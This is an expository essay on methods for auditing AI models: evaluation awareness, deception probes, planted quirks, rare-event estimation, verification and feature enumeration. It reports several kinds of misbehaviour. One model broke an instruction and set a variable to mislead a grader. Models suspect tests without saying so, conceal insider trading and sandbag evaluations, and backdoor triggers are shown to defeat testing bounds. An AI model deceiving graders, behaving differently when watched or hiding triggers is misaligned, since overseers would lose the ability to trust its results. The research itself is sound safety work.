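A model's awareness that it is being tested is a better candidate for something that behaviour alone will not reveal, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that this awareness can change the result of a safety test. Willison (2025) quotes the system card that Anthropic published with its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios because Haiku 4.5, like Sonnet 4.5, had often said it was being tested. The company expected that the model was also aware of this in cases where it did not say so.

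Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure Opus 4.6's unspoken awareness of being tested. They translated the model's activations at 50 random positions in each response into text, and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. It was below 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

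Nobody can observe the model's true belief, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect it. Steering the model towards awareness of testing increased the measure, and steering it away reduced it. Rewriting the prompts to sound more realistic usually reduced it too, though some of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. The measure therefore seems to move in the right direction, but the percentages are not estimates of how often the model believes it is in a test. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model stated its suspicion outright, because it sampled only 50 positions in a response thousands of words long.

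Later system cards report similar findings. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of audit conversations the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes rates of evaluation awareness, and of reasoning about being graded, as "significant, and not always verbalized". According to its card, Claude Sonnet 5 says significantly more often than earlier models did that it is being tested. In *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critic argues that Anthropic still underestimates the problem in that model, and that its automated graders may share the model's assumptions because most come from the same model family.

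These measurements provide information that transcripts cannot. But to find out whether the suspicion affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and observe what the model does, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

During training, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a piece of code. It used one anyway and set a variable declaring that it had not. The false declaration was visible in the code. The model's translated activations also showed unspoken reasoning about using the variable to mislead a grader, which makes a careless mistake a less likely explanation.

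### Probes for deception

Translating activations is too slow for routine monitoring because the verbaliser generates up to about 500 tokens (word fragments) per activation. A probe needs only one small calculation. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples, such as answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave when told to be honest or dishonest. They tested the probes in more realistic settings, including one where the model conceals insider trading and another where it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The probes reached AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

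Those are very good scores for a change of setting, but the researchers considered them too low for a robust defence against deception. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise 10,000 false alarms in a million honest conversations, and a developer who could not investigate that many would have to set a higher threshold and miss more lies. Detectors have since done much worse on spontaneous lies and on questions where the true answer broke an instruction. The 2025 scores show that a probe trained on simple examples can detect particular kinds of deception, but not that it will detect kinds it hasn't been tested on.

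### How well planted flaws stand in for natural ones

Almost all of these results come from "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately given flaws to study. If planted flaws leave unusually clear traces, success in finding them may not carry over to flaws that arise in ordinary training. The researchers who run the audits largely accept this. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that a real model might not have a small set of documents that explains everything wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the kind of narrow training they used changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations.

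In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects how easily it can be found. They gave two small models, of about a billion parameters each, three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. White-box tools still found the quirk far more easily in some of these models than in others.

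In one method, meant to imitate how a flaw might arise naturally, the researchers worked the quirk into the data for one of the developer's original training stages instead of adding a stage at the end. With activation oracles and steering, quirks in these models were nearly always the hardest or second hardest to identify. Quirks were also hard to identify in models that had learned them by imitating another model. Activation oracles succeeded 16.3% of the time with those models, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. The tools generally did best when the researchers could compare the altered model with its original, but the auditor of a commercial model may not have the original.

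More natural methods did not always hide a quirk better. Mixing unrelated text into the training data made some quirks harder to read and others easier. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that, in medical models with planted biases, the effect of training quality depended on the bias. One white-box tool revealed less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their original chat quality. Models with a racial bias revealed more when they were more accurate at their task.

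Planting a hidden objective can also make an audit harder. Treutlein and colleagues point out that their saboteurs would have been trivial to find if the benign models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones. The models with hidden objectives had been trained to resist interrogation, which may not be true of a naturally flawed model. Auditing models trained this way would be a fairer test if models learned to hide their aims on their own.

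Karvonen and colleagues used an AI agent to find odd behaviours that models had developed by themselves, rather than ones researchers had planted, and to test what caused them. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts. The misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

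The researchers then asked another agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether particular changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. It could read the conversation, and in some runs it could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or the new natural-language method. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. Predictors from OpenAI and Google did no better, and the tools did no better after an AI spent a night trying to improve their prompts and settings.

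Their explanation for the contrast with planted flaws is that a secret word may be active inside the model hiding it even when nothing in the conversation refers to it, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In the Gemma example, the cause was in the prompt, and a tool would have had to show which of many visible details produced the error. The causal link was explicit in the translated activations for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour.

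These tools could still find a real hidden objective if it resembles the secret word more than the misleading names. The study also excluded steering and other interventions, because using them would have been close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. But Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on questions with checkable answers is a bad sign for the questions in system cards, whose answers nobody can check. Their group included Samuel Marks, who had led the 2025 audit and helped develop the natural-language method.

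## Assurance about the worst case

Most planted objectives affect many of a model's answers, so auditors have many chances to notice them. Developers also have to worry about failures that occur on very few inputs, which auditors may never try. Standard measurements in machine learning are averages, so a model can score very well and still occasionally fail disastrously.

### Three claims about failure

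Let M be a model, and let D be a distribution of inputs, such as the requests its users send. L(M(x)) is the loss, a number for how bad the output on input x is. B(M(x)) is 1 if that output counts as some stated bad behaviour and 0 otherwise. A developer might make any of these claims:

| Claim | In symbols | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Average case | E[L(M(x))] ≤ ε for x from D | Rare disasters that barely affect the average |
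| Rare event | P[B(M(x)) = 1] ≤ δ for x from D, where δ is tiny | The behaviour occurs less often than δ, or more often if the inputs change |
| Worst case | B(M(x)) = 0 for every x in a stated set S | The behaviour occurs outside S |

Suppose a model answers perfectly except on one request in a million, where it fails disastrously and its loss is 1. Its average loss is 0.000001. The developer could raise that average to 1 by counting each disaster as a loss of a million, but nobody can measure the new average by testing without first observing some of the disasters.

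A rare-event claim becomes a worst-case claim only if δ is smaller than the probability of every input in S, because then even one bad input would push the probability of failure above δ. A language model with a vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens has roughly 10⁴⁶⁸ possible prompts of 100 tokens. If all of them were equally likely, a developer would need a δ below 10⁻⁴⁶⁸ to rule out even one bad prompt.

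Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, hopes to make worst-case claims, such as that a model will never lie or manipulate people. He tentatively suggests doing this by listing all of the model's features, an idea he calls vague and highly speculative. He also suggests that the task might be slightly easier than it looks, because perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter. That would exclude honest mistakes, which no method could realistically rule out.

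Proving anything about deliberate failures, however, requires defining B so that it equals 1 only for those failures, and Olah says it is very unclear how to do that. One option is to use the model's internals, for example by counting a falsehood as deliberate only if a feature for intending to deceive is active. The proof would then cover only deception that involves that feature. If deception can emerge from many separate processes, as a discovered attack does in a chess program, the definition would miss some of it.

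The other option is to look only at what the model does. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests defining catastrophe so strictly that a model could not meet the definition by accident. A long series of steps that ends with the model copying itself to an outside server might qualify. This avoids questions about the model's beliefs, but it doesn't help with lying, because whether a model is lying depends on what it believes.

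### What clean tests establish

Testers usually estimate a failure rate by running the model on random inputs and counting the failures. Suppose they run n independent tests and see none. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A failure rate above 3/n would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher.

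Ten thousand tests without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses would require three billion tests without a failure. If each test were a software task lasting an hour, all three billion would take about 340,000 years of running time, though the developer could spread them over many machines.

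Even this limit depends on conditions that real tests often don't meet. Ten thousand prompts based on a hundred scenarios are not independent, so they provide less evidence than ten thousand independent prompts would. Testers also have to notice every failure. If their grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to about 6/n.

Most importantly, the test inputs have to come from the same distribution as those the model will receive in use. *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025 on FAR.AI's website, describes a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. The model would pass any number of tests on present-day material, but the bound would no longer hold once 2032 began. An attacker who knows a phrase that disables the model's safeguards can invalidate the bound sooner.

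### Searching for failures and ruling them out

Developers already use two alternatives to random testing, and neither requires a human-readable explanation of the model. In adversarial testing, people or programs search for inputs that make the model fail. Finding one disproves the claim that the model never fails on the range of inputs searched. If they find none, the strength of the evidence depends on how thorough the search was, and Wu and Hilton note that models trained to resist one search method are generally still vulnerable to others.

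Neural-network verification can prove that unsafe outputs are impossible for a specified set of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the problem that a verifier solves. The user supplies a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, and the verifier determines whether any input that meets the condition leads to an unsafe output. For example, the condition might allow every pixel in a photograph of a stop sign to change by up to 1%, and the unsafe outputs might be all labels other than "stop sign". If the verifier finds that none of the altered images would receive another label, it has proved a worst-case claim about infinitely many images.

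For networks built from suitably simple operations, a verifier can solve the problem exactly. This takes so much computation that most verifiers instead calculate limits that the output must lie between. These limits can be much too wide. For example, a network that computes the same value twice, as a and b, and outputs a − b will always output 0. A verifier that records only that a and b each lie between 0 and 1 can conclude only that the output lies between −1 and 1. Better verifiers keep track of more of the relationships between values, which takes more computation.

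Most of this work concerns local robustness, meaning a network's behaviour near particular inputs. A guarantee about one photograph of a stop sign does not cover another photograph taken in the rain. Current verifiers cannot handle the largest models. Verifying a language model also requires a formal description of the unsafe outputs, and nobody has one for lying or manipulation.

### Proofs built on an explanation

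A researcher who knows how a model works may be able to prove something about its behavior on all inputs without checking each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on a deliberately simple task, Max-of-K, in which a model has to name the largest of K whole numbers. The main experiment used four numbers between 0 and 63, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences.

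The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, each from a different random starting point. Each had a single layer with one attention head, a component that assigns a weight to each item in the input and copies information from it. On average, the models gave the correct answer for 99.92% of all sequences.

Next, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models did it. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number that is smaller by one, so the largest number in the sequence usually dominates. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers and a direct path that bypasses the head have little effect.

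A proof in their method has two parts. One is a program that takes a model's parameters and calculates a number b. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any model of this type, b can never exceed the model's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular model then proves that

E[f(correct answer, M(x))] ≥ b

where f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every sequence is equally likely. The researchers measure the length of the proof by how many arithmetic operations the program performs.

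The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention blends the items it reads. If a model answers correctly on certain simple sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also answer correctly on more complicated sequences made from the same numbers, so the program only has to check the simple ones. The researchers call this the cubic proof because its length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

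Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Since larger numbers get more attention whatever else is in the sequence, the program can treat all the sufficiently small numbers as a group and assume that whichever does the most damage is present. It can also replace the large table of attention scores with a simpler one that depends only on the size of each number, and then allow for the error this causes. By combining such steps in different ways, Gross and colleagues produced 100 strategies of this kind. With the brute-force and cubic proofs, that makes 102. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

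| Strategy | Operations (approximate) | Proved minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Grouping small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Grouping, with simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Grouping, with a simplified direct path and a crude allowance for error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The researchers compared these proofs by counting how many free numbers would still be needed to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation were correct. Brute force leaves about a billion, since there are 64 possible answers for each of the 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave between 4,000 and 8,000. So shorter proofs generally went with more understanding. Among proofs of similar length, those whose simplified attention scores were closer to the real ones tended to give better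 bounds, although the relationship was loose.

This gives researchers a way to grade explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which two groups studied models trained on the same task and proposed contradictory mechanisms that both seemed valid. If each group turned its account into a proof, the more accurate account should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. But the table also shows that the researchers got a looser bound by relying on their explanation than by using brute force, which needed no explanation and gave the best bound.

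### Why small errors ruin the bound

An explanation never covers everything a network does, and the remainder looks like noise. A researcher running an ordinary experiment can replace that noise with typical values and see that little changes, but in a proof they have to allow for the most harmful values it could take.

The attention scores of the Max-of-K models come from multiplying several tables of parameters. Each table is a simple one plus a small error. The errors hardly affect the product in practice, but Gross and colleagues could not explain why, so they had to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. This gave a limit on the error that was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and a useless bound on accuracy. The problem is likely to be worse in deeper networks. If each layer could at worst double the error it receives, the limit would grow about a thousandfold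 in ten layers and a quadrillionfold in fifty.

The researchers call these "compounding structureless errors" and suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why the noise cancels out. The models in their experiment had only one layer and lacked the ordinary neurons that make up much of a language model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a gold standard for evaluating explanations, but say nobody knows how to get informative bounds from them for much larger models, where superposition adds more noise.

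The proved quantity is also an average. A minimum accuracy of 95.3% allows wrong answers on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof shows that the model is right on every sequence the proof counts as correct, which is a worst-case guarantee for those sequences. It guarantees nothing about the others, and an attacker would choose from those. Only a bound of 100% would rule out every failure, and that was impossible here because the model's exact average accuracy was slightly lower.

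### Explanations that a verifier has checked

In February 2026 Hadad and colleagues applied verification to the explanation itself. The explanations they worked with were circuits, which are subsets of a network's components thought to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing all other components at constant values and checking on sample inputs that the output stays about the same. A circuit can pass this test on every sample and fail it on almost identical inputs.

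Hadad and colleagues require the circuit's output to stay within a set distance of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to a given image. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use a verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than the limit. Their basic algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, leaving it out only if the verifier can certify the remaining circuit.

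On four standard sets of images, circuits found by the usual sampling method stayed within the limit throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits did so in all cases and were only slightly larger. On one set of small photographs, they had an average of 19 components, compared with 16 for circuits found by sampling. But each certified circuit took about 50 minutes to find, compared with a quarter of a second by sampling.

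The results also depended on the values chosen for the excluded components, which researchers often set to zero or to their average. When Hadad and colleagues let these values vary over the range that small changes to the input could produce, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found using zero or average values stayed within the limit, again depending on the dataset. Explanations that have passed only sampling tests, including those of much larger models, may also fail under this kind of test.

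A circuit that provably matches a network also reproduces the network's mistakes, so the guarantee does not make the network safe. A certified circuit is also not always the simplest explanation. In one of the paper's toy examples, three components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁ again, and the two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing any one component changes the result, so the basic algorithm might keep all three, even though the first alone would be enough. The method also depends on existing verifiers, which the researchers say are still limited for state-of-the-art models. The researchers expect the method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve.

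### Estimating rare outputs

Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might get around compounding errors by estimating the typical effect of noise instead of seeking strict proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, takes this approach to rare events. Its researchers want to estimate the probability of a bad output even when such outputs are too rare to appear in a sample. Whether a model fails with probability 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, a hundred thousand random tests will almost certainly find no failures.

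Wu and Hilton studied a simple version of the problem in small language models with one, two or four layers, which they fed random inputs such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. They picked tokens that ranked first on between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion inputs, and found the true frequencies by running about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

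Some of the methods used importance sampling, which deliberately makes the event more common and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the ordinary probability of an input and q(x) is its probability under the altered distribution, then

P(event) = E[(p(x) / q(x)) × 1(event)] for x from q

where 1(event) is 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it does not. An input that is a thousand times as likely under the altered distribution counts for only a thousandth as much. The difficult part is finding inputs that trigger the event, which is the same problem that adversarial testers face.

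Other methods did not look for a trigger. In the best of them, the researchers recorded the model's final activations on 65,000 random inputs and split each activation into two uncorrelated parts. They treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, which gave about 4.3 billion artificial activations. They then calculated how many of these would produce the target token.

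Importance sampling was the more accurate approach, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in the other approach because some triggers are practically impossible to find. They imagine a model that scrambles its input into a code called a SHA-256 hash. No feasible search would find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers.

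The same example shows a limit of rare-event claims. A model might misbehave only when part of its prompt hashes to a value that an attacker chose in advance. On random prompts the probability would be about 10⁻⁷⁷, but the attacker knows a password that hashes to that value and can make the model misbehave at will.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. The search methods often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as exactly zero. The method that recombined activations tended to overestimate the probability of rare events, because uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other.

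Their alternative breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, a program could estimate a probability of one in a million in six steps, each with a probability of about one in ten. It would first estimate how often an activation reaches a level partway to the event, then how often activations at that level reach the next one, and so on. Multiplying the six results gives the final estimate. At each step the program discards the activations that fell short, copies the others and varies the copies slightly.

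This method did better than the recombining method on the one-layer and four-layer models when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the recombining method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model would probably prefer overestimates, within reason, since an underestimate could hide a danger. The new method also relies on a fitted approximation of how the model's activations vary, and if that approximation is wrong in the extremes, the estimate will be wrong too.

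All of these experiments involved tiny models and single tokens, and a developer worried about one token could block it. More important failures would unfold over long texts or many actions. The tokens in Wu and Hilton's inputs were also chosen independently of one another, unlike the words in sentences that people write.

### Estimates without running the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since set itself a more general goal. *Competing with sampling*, which it published in 2025, gives an example of how knowing a model's structure could help. If an output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it, whereas estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million.

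The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If a single trigger made all three true, the probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A hidden objective might well be such a trigger, since it could make a model take several unusual steps together.

The Alignment Research Center wants an algorithm that estimates a model's average output from the model's parameters and an explanation of its structure. The algorithm should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. It should also deduce its estimate from the structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

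In one of ARC's examples, a crude explanation suggests that a function's average output is zero. ARC's algorithm then tries a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1, but the algorithm would estimate 100/2ⁿ, which is close to zero, until it receives an explanation of why the function returns 1. ARC believes that a short explanation exists whenever there is a real pattern. But if an output of 1 represents a catastrophe, an incomplete explanation could lead the algorithm to assign a tiny probability to something that happens all the time.

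In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) achieved its goal for one class of networks, wide random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are made of plain layers of neurons. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that never runs the network. The method starts with a statistical description of the inputs and uses the first layer's parameters to calculate the averages, variances and correlations of that layer's activations, and some more complicated statistics of the same kind. It repeats this for each layer until it reaches the output.

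For a network with n neurons in each layer, the method is in theory faster than sampling by a factor of n at the same accuracy. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, where it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as N random samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that plain sampling did worst in tests on such small probabilities, worse even than answering "zero".

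These networks had random parameters and had learned nothing, which makes the problem easier. Activations in a wide random network roughly follow a bell curve, so the method has to track only the simplest deviations from it. Training can make much more complicated deviations important, and a learned dangerous behaviour would be among these. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that its algorithm will need "advice" about which deviations to track. According to its June 2026 *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC plans to watch for new structure as a model trains and convert it into advice.

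In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls this a gamble. He thinks it very likely that every computational pattern has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding explanations for neural networks is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI that is superhuman at most things makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

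### Whether anyone has to understand the proof

ARC's explanations might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, but its algorithm would use them, so nobody would have to read them. Olah would prefer explanations that people can follow, if those are possible. He compares explanations produced by AI to the proof of the four colour theorem, in which computers checked more cases than any person could follow. He admits that his dislike of such proofs is partly aesthetic.

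A proof can establish a result that nobody understands. The brute-force proof for Max-of-K gives no insight into the model, but its figure is exact. A proof only needs each step to be valid, and a computer can check that more reliably than a person. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the steps, so people could trust a proof even if it came from an AI they didn't trust. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and the organisation intends to automate as much of their work as it can.

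Olah is also concerned that if one AI inspects another and reports that it is safe, people have to trust the inspector, which might have the same faults. This concern applies to an opinion or a summary, but much less to a proof that an independent program can check. Estimates from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) fall somewhere between the two. ARC does not require its algorithm to be able to verify the explanation it receives, because some true facts about a trained model have no short proof. It wants the estimates to be accurate on average over the randomness in training, so anyone relying on a single estimate would have to trust the process that produced the explanation.

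Someone must understand what a proof establishes. This is easy for Max-of-K, where the task is to name the largest of four numbers. For a language model, Wu and Hilton suggest that a researcher could formalise "writes buggy code" by giving the output to GPT-4, asking whether it contains any bugs, and counting the answers that end in "yes". This defines the event precisely enough for a proof, but a proof that it never occurs would establish only that GPT-4 never reports a bug. A capable model could satisfy that condition by writing bugs that GPT-4 does not notice.

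## Listing every feature and dangerous capability

Developers can prove or estimate how often a model does something only if they have thought to define that behavior. In their 2022 paper on superposition, Elhage and colleagues suggested a way to find dangers nobody has thought of. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could search the list for anything dangerous and check what the model does with it. Researchers call this proposal enumerative safety.

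### The argument for a complete list

Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Their argument needs four premises:

1. A model computes its behaviour from features, which are the basic units of the computation.
2. Researchers can find all of the features.
3. They can recognise the dangerous ones.
4. They can trace the circuits of connected features that the dangerous ones belong to.

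Behavioural tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. A complete list of features would describe the model itself, so researchers could make claims about every feature, including those that are almost never active. Elhage and colleagues thought this was the most promising way to show that a network won't do certain harmful things, though they called it only a significant step towards that goal.

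Superposition makes it hard to list every feature in a network. Without it, each feature would have its own neuron, and researchers could list the features by listing the neurons. Elhage and colleagues thought developers could probably train models without superposition, but expected them to perform much worse. The alternative is to untangle the features of an ordinary model after training, as sparse autoencoders try to do. But nobody knows how many features there are to find, a problem researchers would not have with neurons.

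In a footnote to the paper, Elhage and colleagues reject the simplest version of the argument, in which researchers search the list and find no feature for deception. "We expect models that need to represent the world to represent unsavory behaviors", they write. A model with no way to represent deception could not follow the plot of *Othello* or warn a user about a scam. They suggest a subtler claim, that none of the model's deception features takes part in certain circuits, such as those that might determine what the model tells its user about its own actions.

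### Feature, capability and disposition

To refuse a request for help poisoning a neighbour, a chatbot has to recognise that the request is about poison. It needs the same ability to tell a parent which cleaning products to lock away. A safe chatbot will therefore have features for poisons, and an auditor who finds them learns very little about whether it would help a poisoner.

| | What it means in the case of poisons | What would establish it |
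|---|---|---|
| Feature | The model represents the fact that a text is about poison | Activations that respond to such texts and affect the output |
| Capability | The model could give working instructions | The best performance that testers can get out of it |
| Disposition | The model does give instructions in certain conditions | Its behaviour in those conditions |

A model may encode the fact that a substance is poisonous without encoding how to make it. A model that does encode the method may refuse every request for instructions, and one that complies may give instructions that do not work. A developer who removed a model's poison features to make it safer might also stop it from detecting the requests it was supposed to refuse.

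Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a real case of this in Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked the model how to make an illegal drug and estimated how strongly each feature pushed it towards the word "cannot". The feature with the strongest effect was active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse. Someone who saw only those texts would think it was one of the most dangerous features in the model, but here it contributed to a refusal.

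Steering can provide evidence of a capability. Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking someone to send the user money. When the researchers set a feature for scam emails to ten times its highest recorded value, the model wrote one asking for $1,000,000. The model was clearly able to write such an email, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether it tends to, because none of the text the researchers had examined came close to activating the feature so strongly.

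Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into features of this kind, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. When they asked Sonnet questions such as "How do you feel?", one of the most active features concerned AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The model might use this feature to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless, so the activation need not mean that it plans to threaten humanity.

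### What researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the activations of Sonnet's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Many of the features they examined had clear meanings. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another responded to bugs in three programming languages but not to a spelling mistake in an English sentence. When the researchers increased this feature's activation, the model reported an error in code that was correct.

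"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports features for security flaws, flattery, power-seeking, deception and biological weapons. It calls them plausibly useful for safety but says it does not show that any of them is actually useful.

The researchers thought their list was probably orders of magnitude short of complete. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million that were. (Amodei's later figure of more than 30 million seems to include the inactive ones.) Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. With existing methods, finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than it took to train the model.

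Common concepts were much more likely to have a feature than rare ones. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the researchers compared how often each name appeared in text with whether the autoencoder had a feature for it. The chance of finding a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one in N, where N is the number of working features. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion working features for an even chance of having its own.

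This pattern is bad for a safety audit. A model probably learned about an obscure toxin from a handful of documents, so the toxin is less likely to have a feature than a popular fruit is. Researchers could train the autoencoder on more text about toxins, but then they would be searching for a danger they already knew about, when the purpose of the list was to find dangers they didn't know about.

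The autoencoders also failed to explain up to 35% of the variance in the activations they processed, and nobody can assume that this remainder is harmless noise. Sonnet may also spread some features over several layers, in which case a list from the middle layer would show only part of them.

### Whether there is one list to complete

The features that researchers find also depend on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. The smallest of the three autoencoders had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. This is called feature splitting, and it casts doubt on the idea that a model has one definite set of features. It also matters for safety, because autoencoders of different sizes might group concepts related to dishonesty differently, and an auditor's verdict on a model might then depend on which autoencoder they used.

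The best reply so far comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model has a fixed set of true features, which they call atoms, and ask what autoencoders of different sizes ought to find. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active on a given text, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms except the m most common. Their main theorem states that a well-trained dictionary of size m will recover atom i whenever

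pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the dictionary may use a suitable number of features for each text and that no two atoms always occur together. T(m) shrinks as the dictionary grows, so larger dictionaries should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

The reasoning behind this resembles choosing words for a small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every morning might save space with one word for the pair, but would then have no short way to describe a tree in a field. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better across many kinds of scenes, so different people should end up with many of the same words.

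Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. Their autoencoders learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With a standard statistical method that does not look for sparse features, the overlap between collections was at most 15%, and usually almost none.

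They also found that splitting can reverse. In medium-sized dictionaries, a feature for the prefix "a" became harder to find, but it returned in larger ones. This no longer happened when they let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once, so some splitting may result from how researchers set up the training. Small dictionaries can also merge unrelated concepts. One feature responded both to mathematical transformations and to the robots in the Transformers films, and the largest dictionary had separate features for the two.

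These results make it more plausible that there is a definite list of features to find, but they are less helpful for judging whether anyone can complete it. About 30% of the features in the dictionary of 4,096 did not persist, and the theorem guarantees recovery only of common atoms. Peng and colleagues also studied models that represent text but do not generate it, so they have not shown that the same pattern holds in a chatbot.

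### Testing the method with a known answer

Nobody has the true list of features for a real model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but the best recovered 43% of the features and the other three between 7% and 9%. Almost all the recovered features were the most common ones.

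An autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well even if it misses most of the features that produced them. Sonnet's autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance, but that is weak evidence of how many of the features they found. But in a simpler test, where all 3,200 features were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them and another recovered only three. Peng and colleagues used the more successful type, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once.

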